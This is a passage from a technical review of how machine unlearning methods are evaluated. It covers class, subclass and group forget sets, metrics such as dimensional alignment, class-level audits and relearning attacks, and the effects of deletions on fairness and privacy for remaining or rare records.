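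The ranking was unstable even within class deletion. Gradient ascent came second to SimNPO in the first run, but last of four when Wu and Lim averaged over three random seeds and three choices of classes. SimNPO had passed the initial screening, but its progress with a different model, Apertus-8B, was 0.17 for one seed. With Qwen3-4B and the same seed, it was −0.18.

Results were worse on a second dataset, CLINC150, which has 150 intents in ten subject areas and on which Wu and Lim tested only class deletion. The settings that worked on BANKING77 moved the model away from the retrained one. After retuning, the average gain over 48 deleted intents was 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.090, so the true average gain may well be zero. Forgetting a whole class requires the largest change to the model, but an unlearning method may not make that change.

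These experiments also show an exception to the rule that the target accuracy for a forgotten class is zero. The rule holds for image classifiers that learn what each output means from examples alone, but a language model can use an intent's name, such as "transfer timing", to infer which messages belong to it. The retrained models still assigned between 21% and 32% of the deleted training messages in BANKING77 to the right intent, and between 51% and 78% in CLINC150. When Wu and Lim replaced the intent names with meaningless codes and trained new models, the figure was zero or almost zero.

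Forget accuracy for a model that chooses from a list of options means little without the exact list, because the list changes even the target, which is the retrained model's score. One retrained model recognised 27% of the deleted messages when choosing from all 77 options, but 80% when choosing from the four deleted classes and eight random others. SimNPO's progress fell from 0.59 to 0.32 with the shorter list.

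### Why random forgetting looks both pointless and hard

Seo and colleagues think a random sample contains nothing to remove, while He and colleagues find that a random sample is harder to forget than a class. Li and colleagues report that methods are considerably less effective on images from all classes than on images from a single class. The newer results fit both views, because the required change has to be precise even though it is small on average, as shown by the divergence of 0.035 in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* and the first rows of the *MUBox* table.

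*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* suggests why relabelling lacks that precision. Suppose two cat photographs have nearly the same features, and only one is in the forget set. Training the model to call that one a truck will tend to make it call the other a truck too. If the forgotten photograph had no close neighbours among the retained ones, the same training would do less harm.

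A method can limit this damage by training on the retain set at the same time, but pushing too hard may then cause harm elsewhere. On the worst-case images in *Challenging Forgets*, SalUn kept a retain accuracy of 99.98%, but its outputs made the forgotten images look far less familiar than a retrained model's outputs would have. Boundary shrinking did both kinds of damage, and its retain accuracy fell to 78%.

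Whole classes require a large change but less precision. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* shows why in an analysis of the features just before a network's final layer. It finds the few directions along which the retained images vary most, collects them as the columns of a matrix U, and measures how much of each image they fail to describe:

e = ‖UUᵀz − z‖,

where z is the image's features after subtracting an average. In the original model, this error was about the same for the forgotten class and the retained data. In the retrained model, the two differed clearly. The retrained network has learned directions that describe the images it saw, and none specifically for the missing class, whose features collapse into a smaller number of directions.

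This is compatible with Seo and colleagues' finding that the forgotten class lines up better with the retained data after retraining, because the two measures differ. Theirs compares the directions in which the features vary, while the reconstruction error measures how much is left over. A class can line up fairly well with the retained directions and still leave a larger remainder than the retained images do.

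An unlearning method can use this separation to choose what to remove. The paper's method, LOFT, looks for directions in the original model that preserve as much as possible of the retained features and as little as possible of the forgotten ones, then discards everything outside them. Individually chosen examples give a method much less separation to use, because their features can overlap with the retained ones even after retraining.

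### What each scenario can test

A random forget set is a good test of whether an unlearning method removes more than it should. Li and colleagues would have missed SSD's collapse on 1,000 random images if they had tested it only on whole classes. To test whether a method removes individual records, researchers need a forget set of records with high memorisation scores.

Class-wise forgetting tests whether a method can make a large change to a model. PGU and ℓ1-sparse unlearning failed this test in *MUBox*, and forgetting a random sample would not have shown the failure as clearly. Because almost everything the model learned about the class must be removed, the test is much less useful for checking whether a method removes too much. Removing a set of similar classes is more demanding, because retraining without them changes the model's internal features as well as its final answers.

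When the forget set is part of a class, a subclass or a sub-intent, a method must remove something noticeable while preserving performance on closely related data. These tests combine the two kinds of difficulty, so they are a better guide to many group requests than tests on whole classes. However, there is less evidence from them. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* reports only one method's results on sub-intents, and *MUBox* used a random fifth of the airplane class rather than a recognisable kind of airplane.

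It is still uncertain how much of the change in rankings comes from the methods and how much from their settings. Li and colleagues did not retune the methods for each scenario, and Kim and colleagues did not retune them for similar classes. Retuning would make the comparison fairer to the methods, but it usually requires a retrained model to tune against. A company that receives an unfamiliar deletion request doesn't have one, so results without retuning may be closer to what it would get.

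## Why zero accuracy on a forgotten class is weak evidence

When an ordinary image classifier forgets a whole class, the target accuracy on that class is zero. A developer can reach that target while leaving almost everything the model learned about the class in place. Seo and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning only the original model's last layer, which turns internal features into a score for each class. They trained it on a small sample of retained images until the model stopped predicting the forgotten class.

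The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five choices of forgotten class. Accuracies are percentages. A membership score of 1 would mean that every forgotten image looked like training data. The next subsection explains dimensional alignment.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Membership score | Linear probe on the forgotten class | Dimensional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
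| Original | 92.9 | 92.0 | 0.91 | 92.9 | 0.34 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 92.2 | 0.37 | 65.4 | 0.79 |
| Last layer retuned | 0.0 | 92.8 | 0.00 | 92.9 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7 | 85.2 | 0.63 | 66.8 | 0.55 |
| SCRUB | 50.2 | 91.8 | 0.46 | 74.7 | 0.41 |
| MUDA | 0.0 | 92.3 | 0.29 | 66.4 | 0.82 |

By the first three measures, retuning the last layer works at least as well as retraining. But the retuning removed nothing, since a linear probe on the frozen features identifies the class exactly as well as before. The target for the probe is 65.4% rather than zero because features that a network learns from nine classes also describe much of the tenth.

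This trick lowers retain accuracy more as the number of classes grows. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it lowered retain accuracy from 59.1% to 41.2%, which an evaluator would notice. Seo and colleagues mention an even simpler trick that avoids this drop. It sets the forgotten class's bias, a constant added to its score, to minus infinity. The model can then never predict that class, and the scores of all the other classes stay the same.

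Measures based only on a model's outputs can't detect such tricks. This may also be why all the methods in *CoUn* did well at forgetting a class.

### Dimensional alignment

A linear probe learns from labelled images of the forgotten class, so its accuracy depends partly on how the researchers train it. Dimensional alignment needs no further training. Let F_r be a matrix with one column of features for each retained image, and let F_f be the same for the forget set. The eigenvectors of F_r F_rᵀ are the main directions in which the retained features lie. Seo and colleagues keep the k most important ones as the columns of a matrix U, with k set by an estimate of how many directions the features really use. The measure is

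DA = ‖F_f F_fᵀ U Uᵀ‖ / ‖F_f F_fᵀ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Multiplying by UUᵀ discards everything that lies outside the retained directions. DA is therefore 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if nothing is left. In the simplest case, with one forgotten image and one retained direction, it is the cosine of the angle between them, so an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5.

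The measure can reveal failures that a probe misses. Gradient ascent nearly matches the retrained model on the probe, but its alignment is 0.55, compared with 0.79. This suggests the method made the class harder to recognise without moving its images back among the retained ones. Gradient ascent also lowered retain accuracy by seven points.

MUDA's alignment is weaker evidence that it worked than its probe accuracy, because MUDA is trained to increase alignment but isn't trained directly on probe accuracy. A model with poor retain accuracy can also have high alignment. On Tiny-ImageNet, a method that retrains the last few layers from scratch had an alignment of 0.77, slightly above the retrained model's 0.73, but a retain accuracy of only 11.1%.

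### Why ordinary membership inference misleads

Many membership attacks compare forgotten images with test images. After class-wise forgetting, such an attack can succeed just by distinguishing the forgotten class from the others, even if the model never trained on that class.

*Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests such an attack on CIFAR-10 models that had forgotten one class. The attack was right 99.35% of the time for the retrained model and 99.15% for a fine-tuned model that still labelled 60% of the forgotten images correctly. Its accuracy was between 99.1% and 100% for all eight existing methods in the comparison, so it is almost no help in telling which of them worked.

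The size of the models' errors was more informative. The same experiment measured how far the distribution of errors on forgotten images was from the distribution on test images. The distance was 9.6 for the retrained model, 0.9 after fine-tuning and 71.0 after SCRUB. Fine-tuning had done too little, while SCRUB had made the model far more certain of its wrong answers than retraining had.

An evaluator could instead compare the forgotten images with new images of the same class. The retrained model has seen neither, so the target would again be 50%. But this comparison only tests whether the unlearned model treats the forgotten images differently from new ones, so a model that still recognised old and new airplanes equally well could pass.

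The attack that Seo and colleagues used is also weak because it judges membership by the model's confidence, so anything that lowers confidence can look like forgetting. When they retuned the last layer just to make the original model less certain, the membership score fell from 0.91 to 0.02. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* leaves membership inference out of its class-wise tests because it examines whether someone can retrieve the forgotten knowledge.

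### Checking which labels replace the missing one

A model's outputs can still reveal incomplete unlearning if an audit examines the scores of the remaining classes. As described earlier, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that a model retrained without automobiles labels most of them as trucks. They built a class-level audit on this pattern, which works as follows:

1. For each remaining class, train a small classifier to recognise that class from the retrained model's score for it.
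2. Apply these classifiers to new images of the forgotten class and find the one that accepts the most. For automobiles, this is the truck classifier.
3. Train a truck classifier on the unlearned model's scores in the same way, and compare the share of automobiles that it accepts.

A large difference lets an auditor tell an unlearned model from one trained without the class. The truck classifier accepted 90% of automobiles as trucks for the retrained model, 10% for SCRUB and 7% for SalUn. Both methods had removed the automobile label but had not reproduced the retrained model's strong tendency to confuse automobiles with trucks.

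Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also propose a remedy, which gives the model a more realistic target for each forgotten image. They start with the original model's probabilities, p(y | x), remove the forgotten class f, and scale up the others so that they add up to 1:

p̃(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(f | x)).

This assumes that all the other classes gain in proportion, but the retrained model favours similar classes much more strongly. A second step therefore "tilts" the probabilities towards those classes:

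q(y | x) = p̃(y | x) e^(βs_y) / Σ_j p̃(j | x) e^(βs_j).

Here s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten class, based on the last-layer weights for the two classes, and β sets the strength of the tilt. The sum runs over the remaining classes.

Suppose, after the first step, a photograph of a car has probabilities of 0.4 for truck, 0.3 for ship and 0.3 for airplane. If the similarity is 0.2 for truck and zero for the other two, and β is 10, truck's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.83 for truck and 0.08 each for ship and airplane. The model then trains on these targets for the forgotten images and on the usual labels for the retained ones.

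Among all distributions that exclude the forgotten class and have a given average similarity to it, q has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original predictions. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that tilting does at least as well as not tilting for any positive β up to somewhat beyond the ideal value. Finding the ideal value would require a retrained model, so they used β = 10 in all their comparisons.

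The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for models with a forget accuracy of 0. The audit column is the share of forgotten images that pass as the most similar remaining class, averaged over ten choices of forgotten class. U-LiRA, the stronger membership attack described earlier, tests whether unlearned models can be distinguished from retrained ones, and 50% is ideal.

| Model | Accuracy on retained classes | Class-level audit | U-LiRA accuracy |
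|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.83 | 95.27 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 85.60 | 84.78 | 72.57 |
| Random relabelling | 84.74 | 49.21 | 96.79 |
| SCRUB | 91.07 | 10.24 | 71.91 |
| SalUn | 92.11 | 9.62 | 97.50 |
| Tilted reweighting | 94.28 | 95.82 | 71.12 |

Tilted reweighting almost matches the retrained model in the audit, which is unsurprising because it trains the model to produce the pattern the audit checks for. On U-LiRA, a more independent test, it does only slightly better than SCRUB or fine-tuning. An attacker can still tell the unlearned models from retrained ones about 71% of the time. A version that updates only two randomly chosen layers needs less compute and lowers this to about 68%.

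### Recovering a forgotten class

If a model's features still describe a class, a small later change may let the model recognise it again. Several papers published in 2026 find that this is often possible. But the same kind of change can also teach the class to a model retrained without it, because features learned from other classes are useful for recognising it. Recovery is therefore evidence of incomplete unlearning only when it exceeds the recovery of a matching retrained model.

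*An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes much of the apparent success of existing methods to a mismatch between the features and the last layer. The features of images from the forgotten class still cluster together, but the last layer's weights for that class no longer point towards the cluster. The weights and clusters still match for the retained classes.

The paper's linear probes support this account on CIFAR-10. After one class was forgotten, the probe recognised it 92.5% of the time with random relabelling and 92.6% with SalUn, compared with 77.4% for the retrained model. The account is less convincing for a single class of CIFAR-100, where the probe recognised the class more often in the retrained model (85.2%) than in any unlearned model or the original model (75.0%). With ten forgotten classes, the retrained model's figure fell to 60.9%, and the figure for random relabelling was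 again higher, at 72.1%.

To fix this, the paper replaces the last layer's weights for each class with that class's average features. This keeps the weights and features matched, so an unlearning method can't lower forget accuracy just by misaligning them.

Probe results from different papers can't be compared directly. With one CIFAR-100 class left out of training, the retrained model's probe accuracy was 50.8% in Seo and colleagues' experiments and 85.2% in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* An unlearned model with a probe accuracy of 70% would therefore appear to retain too much information about the class by the first reference and too little by the second.

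Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, made the retrained control a central part of their audit. They tested whether someone with full access to an unlearned model could restore a class without any real images. Their score rewards recovery only when the other classes remain usable:

RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f).

R_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the retained classes. The excess, ΔRS, is the unlearned model's score minus the score of a model retrained without the forgotten class.

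The table shows average accuracy (%) on the forgotten class after the audit. Zhou and colleagues proposed the DELETE method in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 |

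On CIFAR-10, the audit restored SalUn, DELETE and Bad Teacher far more than it restored the retrained model, which is strong evidence that these methods had mostly hidden the class. SCRUB's 33.2% is almost the same as the retrained model's result, though it would look like a failure without that control. On Tiny-ImageNet, Bad Teacher was the only method in this table above the retrained model, by about five points.

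Dehghani and colleagues summarise each method by its largest ΔRS over the forgotten classes, because they designed the audit to find the worst case. This makes every method seem to have some excess recovery. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 has a maximum of +0.18, although its average recovery is slightly below that of the retrained model. With ten classes, chance alone will usually produce a positive difference for at least one. The maximum can warn of a vulnerable class, but averages are fairer for comparing methods.

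The choice of control matters even more for models that start from a pretrained network. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between deleting a class from a model's internal features and merely suppressing it in the output. The researchers tested 12 methods on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs. Most of the unlearned models recognised the class again after they restored some of its features.

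One of the 12 methods was retraining, and its model was just as easy to restore. When the forgotten class was birds in CIFAR-10, the retrained model's recognition of birds rose from zero to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer restored. Random relabelling reached 100%, less than five points higher. Jang and colleagues attribute the retrained model's recovery to features that the network had learned before it saw CIFAR-10. Their "retraining" started from the pretrained network and left out only the later training on birds, so it was not retraining from scratch.

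One paper counts a method that resets some layers as a successful deletion because the class could not be restored at all. But if the goal is to match the paper's retrained model, zero recovery is as far from the target as possible. It may also mean the reset removed features useful for other classes.

An attacker with a few photographs of the forgotten class can restore much of an unlearned model's accuracy on it. Using five images, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, raised accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 95.3% after SalUn and 83.8% after DELETE. The same attack raised a model retrained without the class to 58.7%. Dehghani and colleagues ran the attack on their own retrained CIFAR-10 models and recovered only 10.5% on average. Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained model from another study could therefore suggest a large excess in recovered accuracy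 where there is none, or hide a real one.

### Damage near the forgotten class

Over-unlearning is a separate failure that overall retain accuracy can conceal. It damages the model's performance on retained data, especially on images that resemble the forgotten class. For example, a method may change features that the model also uses to recognise lions in order to raise the error on tigers.

*Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) found that forgetting one class also reduced accuracy on similar classes. Forgetting tigers reduced accuracy on lions by 75%, and forgetting scissors reduced accuracy on pliers by 46%. In the tiger test, the median accuracy loss was 28% for the classes most similar to tigers and 11% for the others. Some of this effect comes from a setting in the method that steers it towards similar classes,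 but even with that setting at zero, the correlation between similarity and accuracy loss was 0.63.

Forgetting part of a class can also affect similar classes. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) removed half of the hamster images from the training data and compared unlearned models with a retrained one. The differences were largest in the classes most similar to hamsters, so the paper reports results for the affected classes separately.

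Ha and colleagues looked at individual images instead of whole classes. They selected the 2% of retained CIFAR-10 test images (about 180) whose features lie closest to the average for the forgotten class. The table compares accuracy on those images with accuracy on all retained test images, both in per cent. Spotter is their own method, and OU is their over-unlearning score, where lower is better.

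| Model | All retained test images | Nearest 2% | OU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 57.78 | – |
| Retrained | 94.71 | 81.11 | 0.238 |
| DELETE | 94.03 | 74.44 | 0.122 |
| SalUn | 89.09 | 63.89 | 0.166 |
| Gradient ascent | 81.37 | 37.78 | 0.327 |
| Spotter | 94.00 | 77.22 | 0.023 |

DELETE's accuracy is less than a point below the retrained model's on all retained images, but almost seven points below it on those nearest the forgotten class. This gap counts as damage if the reference is the retrained model, but not if it is the original model. DELETE does much better than the original model on the nearest images, presumably because it can no longer mistake them for the forgotten class. Retraining also removes that wrong answer and improves accuracy further. Gradient ascent does worse than the original model on both sets.

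The OU score avoids the need for retained images, which a company may no longer have. It slightly alters the forgotten images to push them across the boundary between classes, then averages

OU = E_x′[D(p̃_o(· | x′), p_u(· | x′))].

Here x′ is an altered image and p_u is the unlearned model's probabilities. The target, p̃_o, is the original model's probabilities with the forgotten class removed and the rest rescaled. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p_u and p̃_o.

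Retraining gets a higher OU score than SalUn, which implies more over-unlearning, even though the retrained model is much more accurate on the nearest images. This happens because the score's target comes from the first step of tilted reweighting, before the tilt, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues showed that retrained models don't match that target. A high OU score can therefore mean either that a model is damaged or that it has correctly learned to treat the forgotten class as unfamiliar. A model's accuracy on nearby retained images, compared with a retrained model's, is easier to interpret.

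### When suppressed output may be enough

Ha and colleagues accept that their score penalises retraining, because they don't consider the retrained model the right standard for every request. They consider matching it essential when someone wants particular training records removed. When the aim is to stop a model from recognising a class, they ask instead whether the class stays unrecognisable and whether the model keeps its other knowledge. With its stronger setting, Spotter limited recovery using five images to 0.24%, compared with 58.7% for the retrained model. This low recovery serves their goal, even though it departs from the retrained model's behaviour.

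Some uses require little more evidence than zero accuracy on the forgotten class and good accuracy on the others. Suppose a company withdraws a category from a photo-search product because customers find it unhelpful. If the company keeps the model's weights private and customers see only the labels, it matters little that the internal features still describe the category.

A company can get zero accuracy on a forgotten class by disabling that class's output, which takes no training and leaves the other scores unchanged. An unlearning method that achieves only zero accuracy on the class has no advantage over this. A method that takes more computation is justified only if the company has a further need, such as publishing the weights without making the class easy to restore, or removing the influence of a person's photographs from a face recogniser. Zero accuracy on the class doesn't show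 that a method meets either need.

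## Effects on the groups that remain

When some people delete their data, a model can get worse for similar people who never asked for deletion. Random forget sets can't reveal this because removing them hardly changes each large group's share of the data. A random tenth of the training data, for example, contains about a tenth of every large group.

Real deletion requests may be spread less evenly across groups. De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* that wealthier and more educated people are more likely to ask for deletion. They study what happens when most of the forget set comes from one group, which they define as a combination of a label and another attribute. In CelebA, for example, their model predicts whether a person is blond, and one group is blond men. Unlike in subclass forgetting, some members of the group remain in the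 training data, and the model should still work for them.

### Losses under exact retraining

In their main experiments, De Min and colleagues removed half of one group and nothing else, which they call a worst case. Besides CelebA, they used FairFace, where the model predicts a person's age range, and Waterbirds, where it distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images of the affected group. The next subsection explains reweighting.

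| Group | Share of group removed | Original | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (CelebA) | 50% | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 90% | 41.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 50% | 56.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 90% | 55.9 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| African Americans aged 20–29 (FairFace) | 50% | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
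| African Americans aged 20–29 (FairFace) | 90% | 69.0 | 37.1 | 53.9 |

Retraining removes the data exactly, so a faulty unlearning method can't be the cause of these losses. They barely show in overall test accuracy. Removing 90% of the FairFace group lowered accuracy on that group by 32 points, but overall accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Part of the reason is probably that these deletions strengthen a misleading pattern. With fewer blond men in the data, being male becomes an even better predictor of not being blond, and the model applies this pattern to the blond men it later classifies.

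Small groups are more vulnerable to losing accuracy. Blond men make up 0.8% of the CelebA training data, and women who aren't blond make up 44%. Removing 90% of those women had only a mild effect on accuracy for the rest. In FairFace, accuracy fell a lot for African Americans in their twenties, even though they are one of the larger groups. FairFace has dozens of groups, so even a large one is a small share of the data.

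Other studies found weaker effects. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) deleted half of a privileged or an unprivileged group and found that retraining changed fairness only slightly. In *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2024), Oesterling, Ma and colleagues deleted records only from racial minorities in several datasets. In Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, ordinary unlearning methods produced a smaller gap between racial groups. The researchers suggest that a model can generalise better after losing some data, especially outliers.

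The design of the forget sets may explain part of the disagreement. De Min and colleagues deleted only examples that shared one label and one demographic group, which changes the association between label and group. Deleting members of a group regardless of label would change that association less.

### Reweighting the remaining examples

The remedy that De Min and colleagues propose is to retrain on the remaining data but draw examples from the depleted group more often. If group g had n_g examples originally and has r_g left, its weight is

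α_g = n_g / r_g,

and the probability of drawing example i at any point in training is

P(x_i) = α_{g(i)} / Σ_j α_{g(j)},

where g(i) is the group of example i and the sum runs over all remaining examples.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 belong to one group. Deleting 500 of them lowers the group's share from 10% to 500/9,500, or about 5.3%. Each of the group's remaining examples then gets a weight of 1,000/500 = 2, while the other 9,000 examples keep a weight of 1. The weights add up to 500 × 2 + 9,000 = 10,000, so the probability of drawing a member of the group is 1,000/10,000, or 10% again.

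With reweighting, the model in the example trains on the group as often as before, but on half as many different people. This loss of variety matters most when few examples are left. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. Removing 90% leaves about six, and reweighting makes the model train on each of them more than nine times as often. Reweighting raised accuracy on the group by only 1.3 points, and De Min and colleagues blame overfitting to the few remaining images. Overfitting could also make those images easier for a membership attack to detect, but the researchers ran their attack only on the forgotten images.

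If the whole group is gone, r_g is zero and there is nothing to reweight. Cianfarani and Cohen mention another option, collecting new data that resembles what was deleted. That would also restore variety, but the company would have to find new people willing to provide the data.

Reweighting also aims only to restore the original accuracy, which for blond men was less than half the overall figure. A stronger method, group-DRO, gives extra weight during training to whichever groups the model performs worst on. On CelebA it raised accuracy on blond men to 63.1%, but it also raised forget accuracy from 41.9% to 67.4%. De Min and colleagues reject it as a reference because, if a model does better on the forget set than before, an evaluator would struggle to tell whether it has forgotten anything. On FairFace, group-DRO lowered overall test accuracy by 5.8 points.

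### An approximate method

MIU, short for "mutual information-aware machine unlearning", tries to get the same result without retraining. It uses the mutual information between a model's internal features, Z, and the group, G:

I(Z; G) = E[log(p(z, g) / (p(z) p(g)))].

This is zero when the features reveal nothing about the group. A small additional network estimates it, and M stands for that estimate. MIU then looks for weights θ that minimise

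L_r(θ) + M(D_f; θ) + λ (M(D_r; θ) − M(D_r; θ_o))²,

where θ_o are the original weights and L_r is the ordinary error on the retain set. Both terms that involve the retain set use reweighting. Lowering M(D_f; θ) weakens the link between the forgotten images' features and their group, which includes their label. The final term keeps the retained images' features about as informative about groups as they were in the original model, and λ sets its strength.

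De Min and colleagues compared MIU with a model retrained with reweighting. When half the blond men were removed from CelebA, MIU's accuracy on that group differed from the retrained model's by 0.4 points on average. SCRUB and SalUn, also used with reweighting, differed by 1.7 and 9.8 points. Averaged over all six measures, MIU was closest to the retrained model on CelebA and Waterbirds and tied with SCRUB on FairFace.

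High accuracy on the group can also mean that a method has failed to unlearn. With 90% of the FairFace group removed, ℓ1-sparse unlearning with reweighting kept accuracy on the group at 69.8%, compared with 53.9% for retraining with reweighting. But its forget accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 53.6% for the retrained model and 77.5% for the original, so it had probably unlearned very little.

### Suppressing one group in a pretrained model

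Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, tried to make a model stop recognising an entire demographic group. They used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. For each CelebA test photograph, CLIP chose the best of four descriptions, such as "a photo of a young woman". The researchers then suppressed young women, the largest group, in three ways:

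- Prompt erasure sets CLIP's internal representation of the description "young woman" to zero.
- Prompt reweighting does the same after blending that representation into the other three, mostly into the most similar ones.
- The refusal vector method removes from every image's features the direction that best separates young women from everyone else on average.

The accuracies below, in per cent, follow from the changes and gaps that Haruna and colleagues report for one version of CLIP.

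| Method | Young women | Young men | Old women | Old men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 92 | 26 | 45 |
| Prompt erasure | 0 | 93 | 97 | 45 |
| Prompt reweighting | 0 | 78 | 96 | 74 |
| Refusal vector | 64 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Haruna and colleagues describe the jump for old women as a transfer of bias between groups. It is an odd kind of harm, since CLIP now labels old women correctly. The original model apparently labeled most of them as young, and removing that option leaves the correct label.

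The people worse off are the young women, most of whom CLIP probably now labels as old. If it labelled all 10,331 young women in the test set "old woman", only about 15% of the people with that label would be old women. Accuracy within each group doesn't show this, because it doesn't record which wrong labels people get.

The study's summary measures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The redistribution score is the average absolute change in accuracy across the three retained groups. Prompt erasure scores 24 points, almost entirely because accuracy rises for old women. The parity gap, the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy, rises from 73 to 97 points, but it has to be large whenever one group's accuracy is zero. The refusal vector method has the smallest parity gap but most clearly harms the retained groups, lowering accuracy by 30 points for young men and 34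 for old men.

The labels seem to move more by gender than by age. In CLIP's features, the average young woman is closer to the average old woman (cosine similarity 0.945) than to the average young man (0.885). The jump for old women was also at least 59 points in the two other versions of CLIP, with either prompt method.

None of the three methods changes the network's weights, and Haruna and colleagues consider a retrained reference "not applicable". Their results therefore can't show what CLIP would do if it had never trained on young women. Such a model might also choose the nearest remaining label, as image classifiers retrained without a class often do.

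### Privacy leakage from rare records

Random tests can also underestimate how much a model reveals about unusual records. For *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, on emails from the energy company Enron, then unlearned 1% of the emails. They use "minority" to mean any records that share a rare value, demographic or not. In one test, the value was a telephone area code. Houston's code, 713, occurs 135,307 times in the full dataset, while Allentown's, 484, occurs once.

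They compared three forget sets of the same size. "Random" was an ordinary random sample. "Canary" was the same emails with the area code changed to the rarest one before training, so any difference from the random set must come from the area code. "Minority" was real emails with the rarest codes. The measure of privacy leakage is

PL = (AUC_u − AUC_r) / AUC_r.

AUC is the probability that a membership attack rates a forgotten email as more likely to be training data than an unseen one. AUC_u is its value for the unlearned model and AUC_r for the retrained one. Zero is ideal, a positive value means that the method removed too little, and a negative value means that it went too far. These are the results for GPT-2 with an attack based on the model's error:

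| Method | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Retraining only the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

In most cases across methods, attacks, datasets and models, leakage was at least 20% higher for the rare records in the minority set than for the random set. Retraining only the last layers looked nearly perfect on the random set, but its leakage was more than four times as high on the minority set.

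The first row shows that much of the inequality existed before any unlearning. Gradient ascent removed a larger share of the leakage for minority emails (63%) than for random ones (53%), while SCRUB removed a smaller share for minority emails (6%) than for random ones (12%). Rare records can therefore end up more exposed even when a method works at least as well on them, because the model had memorised them more strongly before unlearning.

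Some Llama-2 results were exceptions, mostly where a method overshot the ideal score of zero. Gradient ascent scored farther from zero on the random set (−0.562) than on the minority set (−0.464). Wei and colleagues recommend reporting whichever of the three results is farthest from zero. On that basis, they found that Langevin unlearning, which adds noise during both the original training and the unlearning, best balanced privacy and language performance.

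People whose data stays in the model can also lose privacy when others leave, even with perfect retraining. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a median. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars, and a company publishes the median, 40. The person earning 60 then asks for deletion. With four people left, the company publishes the lower of the two middle values, 30, which reveals the income of someone who made no request.

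A median reveals somebody's income even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also constructed a task that a company can perform once with strong privacy protection. But if the company retrains perfectly after each deletion, an attacker who controls very few records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the whole dataset.

Under one proposed definition of unlearning, an attacker should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the original model and the deleted records reveal. The proof uses an artificial task, so it doesn't show that ordinary classifiers leak as badly as the model in the proof. It does show that matching a retrained model can't guarantee privacy for the people whose data remains.

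### Fairness and fidelity to retraining

A method that perfectly matched the ordinary retrained model would also reproduce its losses in accuracy. In the most extreme FairFace test, it would give the right age range for 37% of African Americans in their twenties, compared with 69% for the original model. An evaluator using the retrained model as the reference would count this as success and give a lower score to a method that kept the accuracy at 69%. An evaluator who also wants to protect the group needs a different reference.

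De Min and colleagues use retraining with reweighting. Oesterling and colleagues instead add a fairness penalty to both the original training and the retraining:

L = L_error + γ [ (1/(n_a n_b)) Σ_{i∈a} Σ_{j∈b} 1[y_i = y_j] (s_i − s_j) ]².

L_error is the usual error, s_i is the model's score for person i, and a and b are two racial groups with n_a and n_b members. The factor 1[y_i = y_j] keeps only pairs of people with the same true label, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours equalised odds, under which both groups get positive predictions equally often among people with the same true label.

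Most unlearning methods with a mathematical guarantee can't handle this penalty. They assume that the total error is a sum of separate terms, one for each record, so that deleting a record removes its term. The penalty compares each record with many others, so deleting one changes all those comparisons. Oesterling and colleagues calculate the combined effect, correct the weights in one step, and rely on noise added during training to satisfy the (ε, δ) definition. In tests with logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, their method stayed close to fair retraining. Both their method and fair retraining became unstable on the Adult dataset when the deletions removed nearly the whole minority group.

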